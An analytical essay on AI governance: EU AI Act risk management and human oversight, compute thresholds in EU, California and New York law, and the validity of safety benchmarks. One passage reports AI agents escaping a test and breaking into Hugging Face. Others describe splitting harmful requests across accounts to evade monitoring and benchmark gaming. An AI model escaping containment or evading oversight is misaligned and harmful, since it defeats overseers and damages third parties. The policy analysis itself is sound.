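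Article 9 also ranks the remedies. The provider must first remove or reduce a risk through the system's design, as far as is technically feasible. It can then add safeguards against what remains, and it must give users information and, where appropriate, training. For the reused score, the seller could redesign the tool so that applicants take a new test for each employer. If that proved impossible, it could have a person review the application of anyone the same score had excluded three times. A paragraph in the manual would not be enough if either of these measures was feasible. This ranking makes it harder to treat a warning as a solution, which is a common way for a risk register to turn into paperwork.

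As in the draft on bias, the provider must set its metrics and thresholds before testing, and they must suit the system's purpose. The Act's definition of risk determines whose harm counts, but not how much harm is acceptable. A provider could list all 300 wrongly rejected applicants in its register, call the remaining risk acceptable and give a reason. An inspector could then dispute that specific judgment, which might not have appeared at all in the register based on the seller's objectives.

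### What human oversight asks of people

When providers cannot remove a risk from a system, they often rely on a person to catch its errors. *Contrôle humain de l'Intelligence Artificielle et normalisation technique* (Ho-Dac and Martinez, 2024) explains that earlier EU laws, such as the data protection rules on automated decisions, required human control without defining what it involved. Article 14 of the AI Act goes further by requiring providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it. The Act leaves the technical details to a standard that is still a draft.

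The Act also requires the provider to enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They cite research that found the bias in medicine, the military, recruitment and public administration. But awareness is a weak remedy, because a recruiter could read a warning in the provider's manual, agree with it and keep accepting the scores.

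Responsibility is also split awkwardly. The provider must make it possible for overseers to be aware of automation bias, while the deployer must choose overseers with the right skills. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the causes of this bias include motivation and working conditions as well as system design. The provider can't control how many cases an employer gives each recruiter or whether the employer punishes slow work.

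The hiring tool from the fairness example shows how much work human oversight can take. It rejected 117 of 200 applicants, and 18 of those it rejected were qualified. A recruiter who looks only at the people it selected will find none of those 18. Reading the 117 rejected applications at five minutes each would take nearly ten hours, most of it spent on people the tool was right to reject. An employer who bought the software to save time is unlikely to pay for this. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) makes the related point that a screening system can influence which applications get attention and how candidates are presented, before a recruiter with full formal authority looks at them.

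In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do the oversight assigned to them. The policies may then do harm by making a faulty system look safe and letting agencies and vendors shift the blame to the person overseeing it. Green would instead require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that its use is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight.

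The Joint Research Centre tested human oversight in an experiment on the kind of decisions that the AI Act covers. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system that either discriminated or was designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, though participants' own biases still affected those decisions. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

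Professionals might take more care at work than in an experiment, because their choices affect real applicants, or less, because they have deadlines. The result suggests that improving the system protects people more than adding a reviewer does, and Article 9 puts these remedies in the same order.

Better technology could make the reviewer's job harder. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy in which AI work keeps getting cheaper while checking it still takes human time. Companies then have a growing incentive to use output that nobody has verified. Automating entry-level work also removes the jobs in which future experts learn to spot mistakes. Using a second AI system to check the first may not help if both have the same blind spots. The model is theoretical and does not measure how fast oversight is weakening, but its premise is plausible for recruiters,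 who cannot read applications any faster than before.

Human oversight can also fail when a person overrules a system that was right. Ho-Dac and Martinez mention aviation, where safety concerns led the industry to replace many manual operations with automatic ones. A standard that just required more human intervention could therefore make some decisions worse. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on automation bias. An auditor would then have grounds to reject a warning in a manual if experiments had shown that such warnings do not work.

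### Certifying an emotion recognition system

Under the AI Act, many providers will assess their own systems. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, tried this with software that distinguishes anger, fear, calm and surprise in faces. The software belonged to an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's expression. They used a catalogue of questions from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The catalogue relies mainly on documentation and is not a harmonised standard.

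The rebuilt original system had a documented accuracy of about 54%, roughly twice what guessing would achieve with four emotions. Technical tests then revealed a problem that this figure had hidden. The system's average confidence in its answers was only about 27%, where 25% would mean that it regarded all four emotions as equally likely. Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, showed the same thing:

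H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the system assigns to emotion i. H reaches its maximum, ln 4 or about 1.39, when all four probabilities are equal, and the system scored 1.38. Its answers were still right more often than chance, but its confidence barely helped an operator decide which ones to trust. An assessor who read only the documentation would have missed this.

Autischer and colleagues then redesigned the system, added training images and labelled the images by sex, race and age. Accuracy rose to 68%, above the 60% minimum, and average confidence rose to 79%. They concluded that the new system met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness. The exercise improved the system more than would be expected if compliance were only symbolic.

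But the certified system was still only 46% accurate for people aged 70 and over, compared with more than 68% for every younger age group. Autischer and colleagues could not find more training images of older people, and they accepted the gap because older people were not the installation's main audience. They add that the gap would have to be fixed before the system was put to other uses. Yet they summarize the result as "comprehensive fairness across demographic groups", and a buyer who read only that would not expect the system to be wrong about most older faces.

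If the 79% and the 68% refer to the same test images, the new system is overconfident by about ten percentage points. Its higher confidence may give operators too much reason to trust its answers, whereas the old system gave them too little. This matters if operators are prone to automation bias.

An outside assessor could repeat most of these measurements, because Autischer and colleagues published the code and named the datasets. Other questions would remain open:

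- Software had guessed the race and age of the people in the photographs, so the fairness figures depend on how good those guesses were.
- The assessment covered only two of the catalogue's six areas. Others also carried a medium risk, but there was no time to examine them, and human control was among the areas left out.
- The tests compared the system's answers with the labels on the photographs. They could not show whether a person who looked calm felt calm, which is a question of construct validity.

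The certificate also doesn't establish whether the software can be used legally. Since February 2025 the Act has prohibited emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Software allowed in a gallery could therefore be banned in an office, even though its test results are the same.

### What procedures are good for

Defenders of procedural standards can accept most of this and still prefer them to a law with no procedures. An inspector who suspects a hiring tool can use a register or a test report to ask why the maker released the tool after its own test had shown a problem, and who approved the release. Without those records, the inspector has to reconstruct what the maker knew.

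The American court cases also support this defence. A woman sued Mississippi Power & Light after it refused her a promotion, citing its policy against employing relatives because her husband also worked there. The court examined the policy and how the company had used it. The company had often not applied it to men whose wives worked there, and promoting her would not have broken its exact terms. She won in 1986, helped by a written policy that the court could compare with the company's conduct. In the sample as a whole, employees were far more likely to win when a judge examined a structure and found it inadequate, although a judge who reaches that conclusion has already largely decided the case.

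Some procedures also change results without a lawsuit. Krieger and colleagues cite earlier research which found that agreements holding companies accountable for goals and timetables for hiring or promoting women and minorities increased their numbers in management. Diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programmes did little. This suggests that a procedure works better when it has a measurable goal and somebody is accountable for reaching it. A rule that "a trained person reviews rejected applications" sets no such goal and makes nobody accountable. A standard could instead require the employer to mix unmarked applications that the tool had wrongly rejected into the reviewers' normal work, record how many of those rejections they correctly reverse, and name a manager who must act if the share is too low. Laux and Ruschemeier note that automation bias is hard to prove when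 nobody knows the correct decision. This test would avoid that difficulty because the employer would know the correct decision for the planted applications.

To show that a standard improves outcomes, researchers would need to compare what happens to people with and without it. They could introduce a procedure in similar offices at different times, in random order, and measure how many qualified applicants each office wrongly rejected before and after. If record-keeping increased but the rate of wrongful rejections stayed the same, the procedure would have added paperwork without protecting applicants from those errors. Counting certificates would not measure outcomes, and simply comparing certified and uncertified companies would not isolate the standard's effect, because careful companies are more likely to seek certification.

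Nobody can yet run this comparison for the legal duties that EN 18286 supports, because those duties apply to hiring systems only from December 2027. Until then, authorities and researchers can record how often hiring tools reject qualified people. Without those figures, they will struggle to tell whether the standard made a difference.

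## Do computing thresholds and safety benchmarks track danger?

Authorities can count the qualified people a hiring tool rejects and then order a correction. But they can't wait for harm from an AI model that might help someone make a biological weapon, because a single failure could kill thousands of people. Lawmakers want a warning sign before any harm occurs, and they have mostly chosen the amount of computation used to train a model. Developers and regulators examine particular models more closely with benchmarks, which are standardised sets of questions or tasks.

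Computing thresholds and safety benchmarks track danger less well than they appear to. Some of the most capable models of 2026 were trained with too little computation to count as frontier models under California law, and several well-known safety benchmarks mostly measure general ability.

### What the laws count and what follows

A language model learns through an enormous number of additions and multiplications, called floating-point operations. Engineers estimate the total for a standard model with a simple formula:

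training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and 10 trillion training tokens (word fragments) takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train. That is just above the compute threshold in the EU AI Act and far below the one in California and New York.

| Law | Threshold | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | The law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft |
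| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | The developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |

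The American laws are similar because New York used SB 53 as a blueprint, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). Under SB 53, anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer", the National Law Review explains. But the law requires a transparency report only for models that are themselves above the threshold.

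SB 53 counts the computation used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. It doesn't count the computation used when people run the finished model.

### The case for counting operations

The 10^26 threshold first appeared in an American executive order of October 2023, which the next president revoked in January 2025. The order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and set a much lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

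*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of computing thresholds. They argued that models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and that more capable models can do more harm. Developers also know roughly how much computation a model will need before training starts, whereas they can test its abilities only once there is a model to test, and count its users only after release. Outsiders can in principle check the figure against data centre records. Heim and Koessler still considered computation an imperfect proxy for risk. They wanted regulators to use it to select models for closer examination, and to decide on safeguards only afterwards.

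*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) proposes the same roles for thresholds. Compute thresholds serve as an initial filter, capability thresholds concern what a model can do, and risk thresholds concern how much expected harm is tolerable. The paper praises the EU and the executive order for using compute mainly as a filter.

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, objected in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computation and risk was uncertain and changing quickly. Small models were already outperforming much larger ones from a year or two earlier. Heim and Koessler acknowledged Hooker's warning that compute thresholds could soon become obsolete.

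Older evidence supported that warning. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) tracked the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. By 2019, developers could match it with 44 times fewer operations, which means efficiency had improved about 1.7-fold a year. According to the paper, gains from better algorithms and better hardware also multiply. If each year algorithms become six times as efficient and hardware gives 1.4 times as many operations per dollar, an ability that costs $100 million to train will cost about $12 million after one year and $1.4 million after two.

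### How quickly a fixed number goes out of date

Measuring efficiency is harder for language models than for AlexNet, because researchers keep replacing the tests. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years or even months, so a model from 2021 and one from 2025 may never have taken the same one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by putting models and benchmarks on a single scale. They treat the score of a model m on a benchmark b as:

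score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model 4 points above the difficulty scores 98% and one 8 points above scores 99.97%, so the benchmark barely distinguishes them even though the second is much more capable. Models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared, as long as enough other models' scores link those benchmarks.

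Ho and colleagues then compared how much computation models from different years needed to reach the same capability, and estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The table applies this rate and two slower ones to a capability that takes 10^26 operations today.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after 1 year | After 2 years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
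| 1.7-fold (the AlexNet rate) | 5.8 × 10^25 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 4.3 years |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 years |

So at the sixfold rate, a legislature that cuts its threshold to a tenth gains only about 15 months. The exact rate is uncertain, and Ho and colleagues describe their estimate as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. Even at the slowest rate in the table, progress would overtake a fixed threshold within the normal lifetime of a statute.

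Computation has also moved to places where the thresholds don't count it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites the reliance on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a mass of text, as an example of "how a proxy can go wrong". Reinforcement learning has since become more important, and so has test-time compute, the computation a model uses while it works on an answer. More test-time compute often gives better results. SB 53 covers reinforcement learning, so this criticism applies to it only in part. Suppose a model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train, and its developer later lets it reason for a hundred times as long about each problem. The model may now solve virology problems that it used to fail, but its legal status in California is unchanged.

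Some dangerous systems are small. Brundage and colleagues point out that a system trained on particular kinds of data might be dangerous in one area but do badly on general benchmarks. The executive order set a lower computing threshold for biological models to try to address this problem, but neither SB 53 nor the EU's 10^25 presumption has an equivalent.

### Frontier models below the frontier threshold

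Until recently, people outside the leading companies could only guess how much computation the newest models took. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed some of this information in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10^26 operations. He also wrote that progress in algorithms had contributed more than computation to recent gains in ability (Kaplan, 2026).

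This is the most direct evidence that the 10^26 threshold no longer serves its purpose. California wrote SB 53 for the most advanced models, but some of them are not "frontier models" under its definition. Anthropic may still be a frontier developer because of another model, in which case it would have to publish a safety framework. But it would not have to publish a transparency report for a new model below the threshold, however capable that model was. The EU's lower threshold works better here, since a model that took 5 × 10^25 operations would be well above it.

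Kaplan adds that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models have typically been too high. This weakens Heim and Koessler's argument that outsiders can verify the number. An authority with access to a company's records could still do so, but journalists and researchers relying on public information would probably have concluded that the law covered some models that were really below its threshold.

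Computation still matters. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company with a lot of it can run more experiments and find better algorithms, even if no single training run is very large. A company's total computation might therefore be a better measure of its position than the size of its largest model.

### Does it matter if a filter is imperfect?

Defenders can reply that the thresholds were only meant as a filter. This is a good answer to complaints that 10^25 is too low, because if the filter flags a harmless model, closer examination corrects the error and only some time is wasted. But it does not adequately address the problem in Kaplan's figures, because nothing corrects the error when the filter misses a dangerous model that nobody is then obliged to examine.

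To illustrate the trade-off, suppose developers release 60 large models in a year and ten of them deserve close scrutiny. A threshold of 10^26 flags five models, including four of the ten. A threshold of 10^25 flags 30 models, including nine of the ten. The lower threshold therefore requires 25 more examinations and finds five more models that deserve scrutiny. If an examination costs €200,000, each of those five costs €1 million to find. That seems cheap if the harm would be a pandemic, but less so to the founder of a small company whose harmless model is one of the 21 false alarms.

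The technology investor David Sacks made the founder's argument in October 2026 about a federal bill, drafted by Anthropic, that would set the threshold at 10^25 operations. He expected the bill to "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The word "eventually" is fair because, as operations get cheaper, more companies can afford 10^25 of them, and most of those companies will be well behind the leaders. A fixed threshold can become too high to catch efficient, capable models and, at the same time, too low to exclude ordinary ones. Moving it in either direction makes one of these errors worse.

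Whether a computing threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the law's purpose. The AI Act describes high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Under that definition, the threshold should track the most advanced models, and could rise if their developers start to use much more computation. SB 53 is concerned with catastrophic risk. If a model could help to make a weapon in 2025, an equally capable model can presumably still do so in 2028, when many companies can afford to train one. A threshold for that danger has to keep falling, and would eventually cover many small developers. Better defences, such as wider screening of synthetic DNA orders, could slow the fall by making the same capability less dangerous.

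### The corrections written into the laws

The EU's legislators expected the threshold to become outdated. A model that crosses 10^25 is only presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider can rebut the presumption by showing that the model exceptionally poses none. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria, listed in an annex, include the model's benchmark results, the kinds of input it handles and its number of users. The AI Act also expressly allows the Commission to change the threshold for reasons such as algorithmic improvements. It can do this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without reopening the AI Act. The threshold was still 10^25 in late 2026.

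Designation is the better remedy for an efficient model because it depends on what the model can do. But the Commission needs a reason to look at a particular model. A popular chatbot that does well in public tests is easy to notice, while a model that a company uses only inside its own laboratory has no public users and may have no published scores.

California gave its officials less power. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the state's Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators replaced that power with a yearly report from the Department of Technology, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The report can only recommend changes, so the legislature has to pass a new law to make them. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first report as due by 1 January 2027.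 The Department collected public comments for it until 1 June 2026 through a form on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

The Department's recommendations are supposed to make the definitions reflect technological developments, but several of the criteria in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* concern convenience. The Department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A count of operations does well on the first two and, given a company's records, on the third. A test of dangerous abilities does badly on the first, since nobody can run it on a model that doesn't exist yet. The Department could therefore follow its instructions and still recommend another threshold based on the number of operations.

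ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) also includes a legislative finding that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. Given a sixfold yearly gain, these models could pose that risk soon after a frontier model first does.

New York's law creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Its annual reports will give legislators a regular chance to reconsider the figure.

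### Proposals to lower California's threshold

The first serious attempt to use this process came before the Department's report, when Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill to rewrite SB 53, on 7 December 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), who supports the bill, summarises it in his commentary *RTFB* as adding evaluators who work inside the companies, stronger enforcement and a threshold of 10^25. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, also wants a lower threshold.

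The new figure would roughly restore SB 53's original scope. At a sixfold yearly gain, an ability that took 10^26 operations when the governor signed SB 53 in September 2025 took about 1.2 × 10^25 by December 2026. But a California law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, when the same ability would take about 1.8 × 10^24 operations and the new threshold would be more than five times too high. A formula that lowered the threshold every year would avoid this delay, but it would also extend the law to new companies every year without a vote by legislators.

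AB 1 would also change SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which depends partly on whether an incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would reduce that number to one. The need for a change became clear in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state considered the attack to be below SB 53's threshold for reporting. Bauer-Kahan's office describes the position as unclear, according to Lost Coast Outpost. Neither account gives the compute threshold as the reason. The definition of harm is a likelier explanation, because the attack injured nobody. A developer can therefore be well above the compute threshold of 10^26 and still have no duty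 to report an incident that alarmed many AI safety researchers.

Another bill, SB 27, would limit how much of their computation the largest developers may devote to AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, explain in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) that it applies to a developer that has both trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. Requiring both conditions answers much of Sacks's objection, since few start-ups spend that much. But the bill would not cover an efficient developer that meets only one of them.

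Brundage and colleagues mention the opposite arrangement, in which meeting any one of several thresholds would be enough. A law could cover a model if it took 10^25 operations, matched last year's leading models on general benchmarks, or did well on a test of biological knowledge. This would miss fewer efficient and specialised models but produce more false alarms. Brundage and colleagues would let technically knowledgeable regulators grant quick exemptions to reduce the burden of those false alarms.

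Another option is to rely less on the computing threshold. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. If companies below the threshold also had to follow basic rules, a model that the threshold missed would still have undergone some tests.

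### Measuring the model directly

A measure closer to ability would go out of date less quickly as algorithms improve. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier AI if it does at least as well on general benchmarks as the best systems of a year earlier. They acknowledge that a slowdown in progress would change the number of covered systems even if the danger stayed the same. The definition also stops covering a model once the leaders are more than a year ahead, although the model has not become any safer.

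Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed another measure in November 2026. Pretraining loss describes how well a model predicts text:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ

Here n is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If the model typically gives the correct token a probability of one quarter, the loss is ln 4, or about 1.39. A better algorithm lowers the loss even if the number of operations stays the same, so a limit based on loss still applies to efficient models. Pachocki suggested that laboratories adopt common limits and promise not to pass each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

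Kaplan, who published Anthropic's own loss figures in reply, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss is measured on the raw model, before reinforcement learning teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems. A company at the limit could stop improving the raw model and put more effort into reinforcement learning, which would make the model more capable without changing the loss. A similar shift has already weakened thresholds based on pre-training.

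### Safety benchmarks that measure ability

Every proposal to use thresholds as a filter relies on somebody examining the flagged models, which is becoming more difficult. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the independent evaluator METR, warns that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure. The EU has no harmonised standard for testing general-purpose models, only a voluntary code of practice, so developers have to choose among existing benchmarks.

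Many benchmarks carry the word "safety" or a related word, such as "truthful" or "ethical". Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether these benchmarks measure anything that ordinary benchmarks miss. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of dozens of language models on common tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.
2. They reduced these scores to one number per model with principal component analysis, a method that finds the single scale along which the models differ most. They treated that number as the model's general capability.
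3. They ranked the models by capability and by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship.

The correlation with capability varied widely between benchmarks. It was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people to repeat popular misconceptions, and similar for a benchmark of moral judgement. For some measures of social bias and of resistance to manipulation, it was weak or negative.

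A correlation of 0.8 means that general capability accounts for about 64% of the variation in the rankings. A company could therefore train a larger model, see its TruthfulQA score rise and announce progress on safety without having done any safety work. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing" and recommend that safety researchers focus on properties that don't improve automatically with scale.

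The recommendation goes a little too far if the aim is to protect users. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine is better off with a model that knows the right answer, whatever made it more accurate. The correlation is a reason to doubt claims about what caused an improvement, but the improvement can still be useful. The correlation also makes the benchmark a bad warning sign, because the most capable models will usually get the best scores.

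Ren and colleagues found, however, that more capable models did much worse on a benchmark that penalises knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. A model can therefore look safer than its predecessor on TruthfulQA but more dangerous on this benchmark, and its greater knowledge may explain both results. The finding also gives some support to Heim and Koessler's original argument, because it links capability to at least one kind of danger.

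### Weak definitions and hidden failures

Problems of construct validity are common in all kinds of benchmarks. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Even where a benchmark's makers defined the concept they wanted to measure, about half of the definitions were contested. "Harmlessness" is contested, for example, because people disagree about whether a model that refuses to tell a worried parent how a poison works is being harmless or just unhelpful.

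Only 16% of the benchmarks came with statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty for comparing models. Suppose one model answers 90% of 200 questions safely, and another answers 93% of a different 200 safely. The standard error of the difference is about 2.8 percentage points, so the 3-point gap could easily be chance, and a buyer would have little evidence that the second model was safer.

An average can also hide how often a model fails. Kelly and colleagues (2026) wrote *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. They started from questions that some model had answered wrongly. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The average for those five fell to 86% when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly different versions of a question. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a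 model's best performance and hide its worst.

The exam doesn't test safety, but the distinction between a model's worst and best responses over many attempts is important in safety testing. Safeguards depend on the worst response. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. A benchmark that includes each request only once would still show a reassuring 99% refusal rate. When evaluators test for dangerous abilities, they need to find the model's best response, because an attacker who can recognise a working design needs the model to succeed only once. They have to give the model many attempts and plenty of time to reason, or they will underestimate what a determined user could get out of it.

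### A benchmark designed to resist gaming

AILuminate is a more careful safety benchmark. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that is best known for measuring the speed of AI hardware, released version 1.0 in December 2024. It covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide, privacy and weapons of mass destruction. The system being tested responds to thousands of prompts, and a group of specially trained AI models checks whether each response breaks the benchmark's written rules.

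The main protection against gaming is secrecy. MLCommons keeps 12,000 of its roughly 24,000 prompts hidden for official tests and uses the rest for practice. A system trained on the practice prompts might do well on them and worse on the hidden ones. Developers also don't get access to the models that judge the responses, so they can't tune a system to their scoring.

MLCommons also had to decide how many bad responses are acceptable. It gives five grades, most of them relative to a reference built from two of the safest small models that anyone could download at the time:

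| Grade | Share of responses that break the rules |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference's share |
| Good | Between half and 1.5 times the reference's share |
| Fair | Between 1.5 and 3 times |
| Poor | More than 3 times |

If the reference broke the rules in 4% of its responses, the limit for "Good" would be 6%, and a system that broke them 700 times in 12,000 (5.8%) would still earn that grade. The grade shows how a system compares with others, so a school can't use it to decide whether 5.8% is acceptable for a chatbot that talks to teenagers. Only the top grade has an absolute limit, of fewer than 12 bad responses in 12,000.

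Secrecy also can't widen what a benchmark covers. Version 1.0 judges single responses in a chat, so it wouldn't detect an agent that breaks into another company's computers while working on an innocent task. It also wouldn't detect a user who splits a harmful project into harmless-looking requests and spreads them over several accounts. Brundage and colleagues say researchers demonstrated this method before investigators found people using it. A developer can detect it only by monitoring its whole service, and a test of the model alone doesn't assess that monitoring.

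Results also go out of date quickly, because developers keep changing their models, the surrounding software and the amount of reasoning they allow. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that every audit list the conditions under which its findings hold, and that the findings lapse automatically when those conditions change. For a safety benchmark, those conditions would include the version of the model, the tools it can use and how long it may reason. A company that doubled the reasoning time would then have to retest the model before it could continue advertising its grade.

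## Should technical committees settle questions of value?

MLCommons gives its top safety grade only to chatbots that break its rules in fewer than one response in a thousand. It could have chosen one in a hundred or one in a million, and no experiment would have shown which number was right. Companies are free to ignore that grade, but they have much more reason to follow the standards CEN and CENELEC write for the EU AI Act, because companies that do are presumed to meet the legal requirements those standards cover. A number that these two bodies choose, or decline to choose, therefore affects the legal protection of people who had no say in it.

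*Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2024) uses the term "hard normative questions" for decisions such as which idea of equality a system should follow and how much accuracy it may give up to protect privacy. Many critics think technical committees should not settle these questions. A Weizenbaum Institute policy paper warns that the Act may rely too heavily on private governance and so weaken democratic oversight. But when a committee leaves them open, the company that sells the system usually decides.

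### From load limits to rights

Engineers can test a lift by loading it beyond its rated weight. Everyone agrees that the cabin should not fall, and the test shows whether it does. EU product law developed around goods of this kind. *The European Union's AI Act* (Smuha, 2025) describes how the Commission's 2020 plans treated AI much like toys, measuring instruments and fertilisers.

Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, argue that this method does not work for fundamental rights. Before the AI Act, the EU had never used harmonised standards to show that a product respects rights. The EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation mentions health, safety and the environment, but not rights. A standard can set a minimum fire resistance for a door. A similar threshold for equality would specify how much discrimination is acceptable, and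 Gornet and Maxwell think no such threshold could be universal or lawful. They would leave that judgement to regulators and courts.

Courts must consider why someone interferes with a right as well as how much. Suppose two employers record where their staff are every minute. One runs a mine and needs to find people after a collapse, while the other runs an office and wants to know who takes long breaks. The data and the error rate are the same, but a court would be much more likely to accept the first system. It would ask whether the aim is legitimate, whether the recording is necessary and whether a less intrusive method would work. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2022) explains that discrimination law requires similar weighing, which makes it hard to turn into general rules for use in advance.

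Orwat and colleagues also criticise attempts to measure privacy directly. One such measure, k-anonymity, requires each person in a dataset to be indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others. With k set to 20, the office could give its managers only reports in which every employee is indistinguishable from at least 19 colleagues. Employees might still skip their breaks because they know the company is tracking them. The measure covers anonymity, but the right to privacy also protects people's freedom to act without feeling watched.

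Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal prohibited automated credit decisions based solely on protected characteristics such as sex. According to Orwat and colleagues, it also objected to judging an applicant's creditworthiness from statistics about other people. Equal error rates across groups would not resolve that second objection, because the tribunal wanted the lender to consider the individual.

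The legal scholars Almada and De Gregorio say the AI Act has a "dual soul". According to *European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge, 2026), they argue that product safety law relies on technical compliance and standardised assessment, whereas threats to rights and democracy often depend on context. The Act tries to deal with both product safety and these threats through the same procedure.

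The contrast with product safety is real but easy to exaggerate, because safety standards also contain value judgements. A load limit, for example, reflects somebody's decision about how large a safety margin was worth paying for. Committees can usually settle such questions because people agree on what the harm is and that less of it is better. People often disagree about fairness, and the hiring example showed that a change which helps one group can disadvantage another. Gornet and Maxwell also argue that AI is too unpredictable for fixed performance thresholds, but this point is weaker because, as they acknowledge, machinery standards already set error rates for safety components.

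### The dilemma of precision

A committee that writes an exact standard makes the value choice itself, without a mandate from voters. A vague standard leaves the choice to the provider, who also has no mandate and has a financial interest in the result. This dilemma arises even in requirements that sound purely technical.

Robustness is a good example. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, but gives no measure or threshold. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) starts by defining a system as robust if small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output. It then shows that testing for this requires answering several further questions first.

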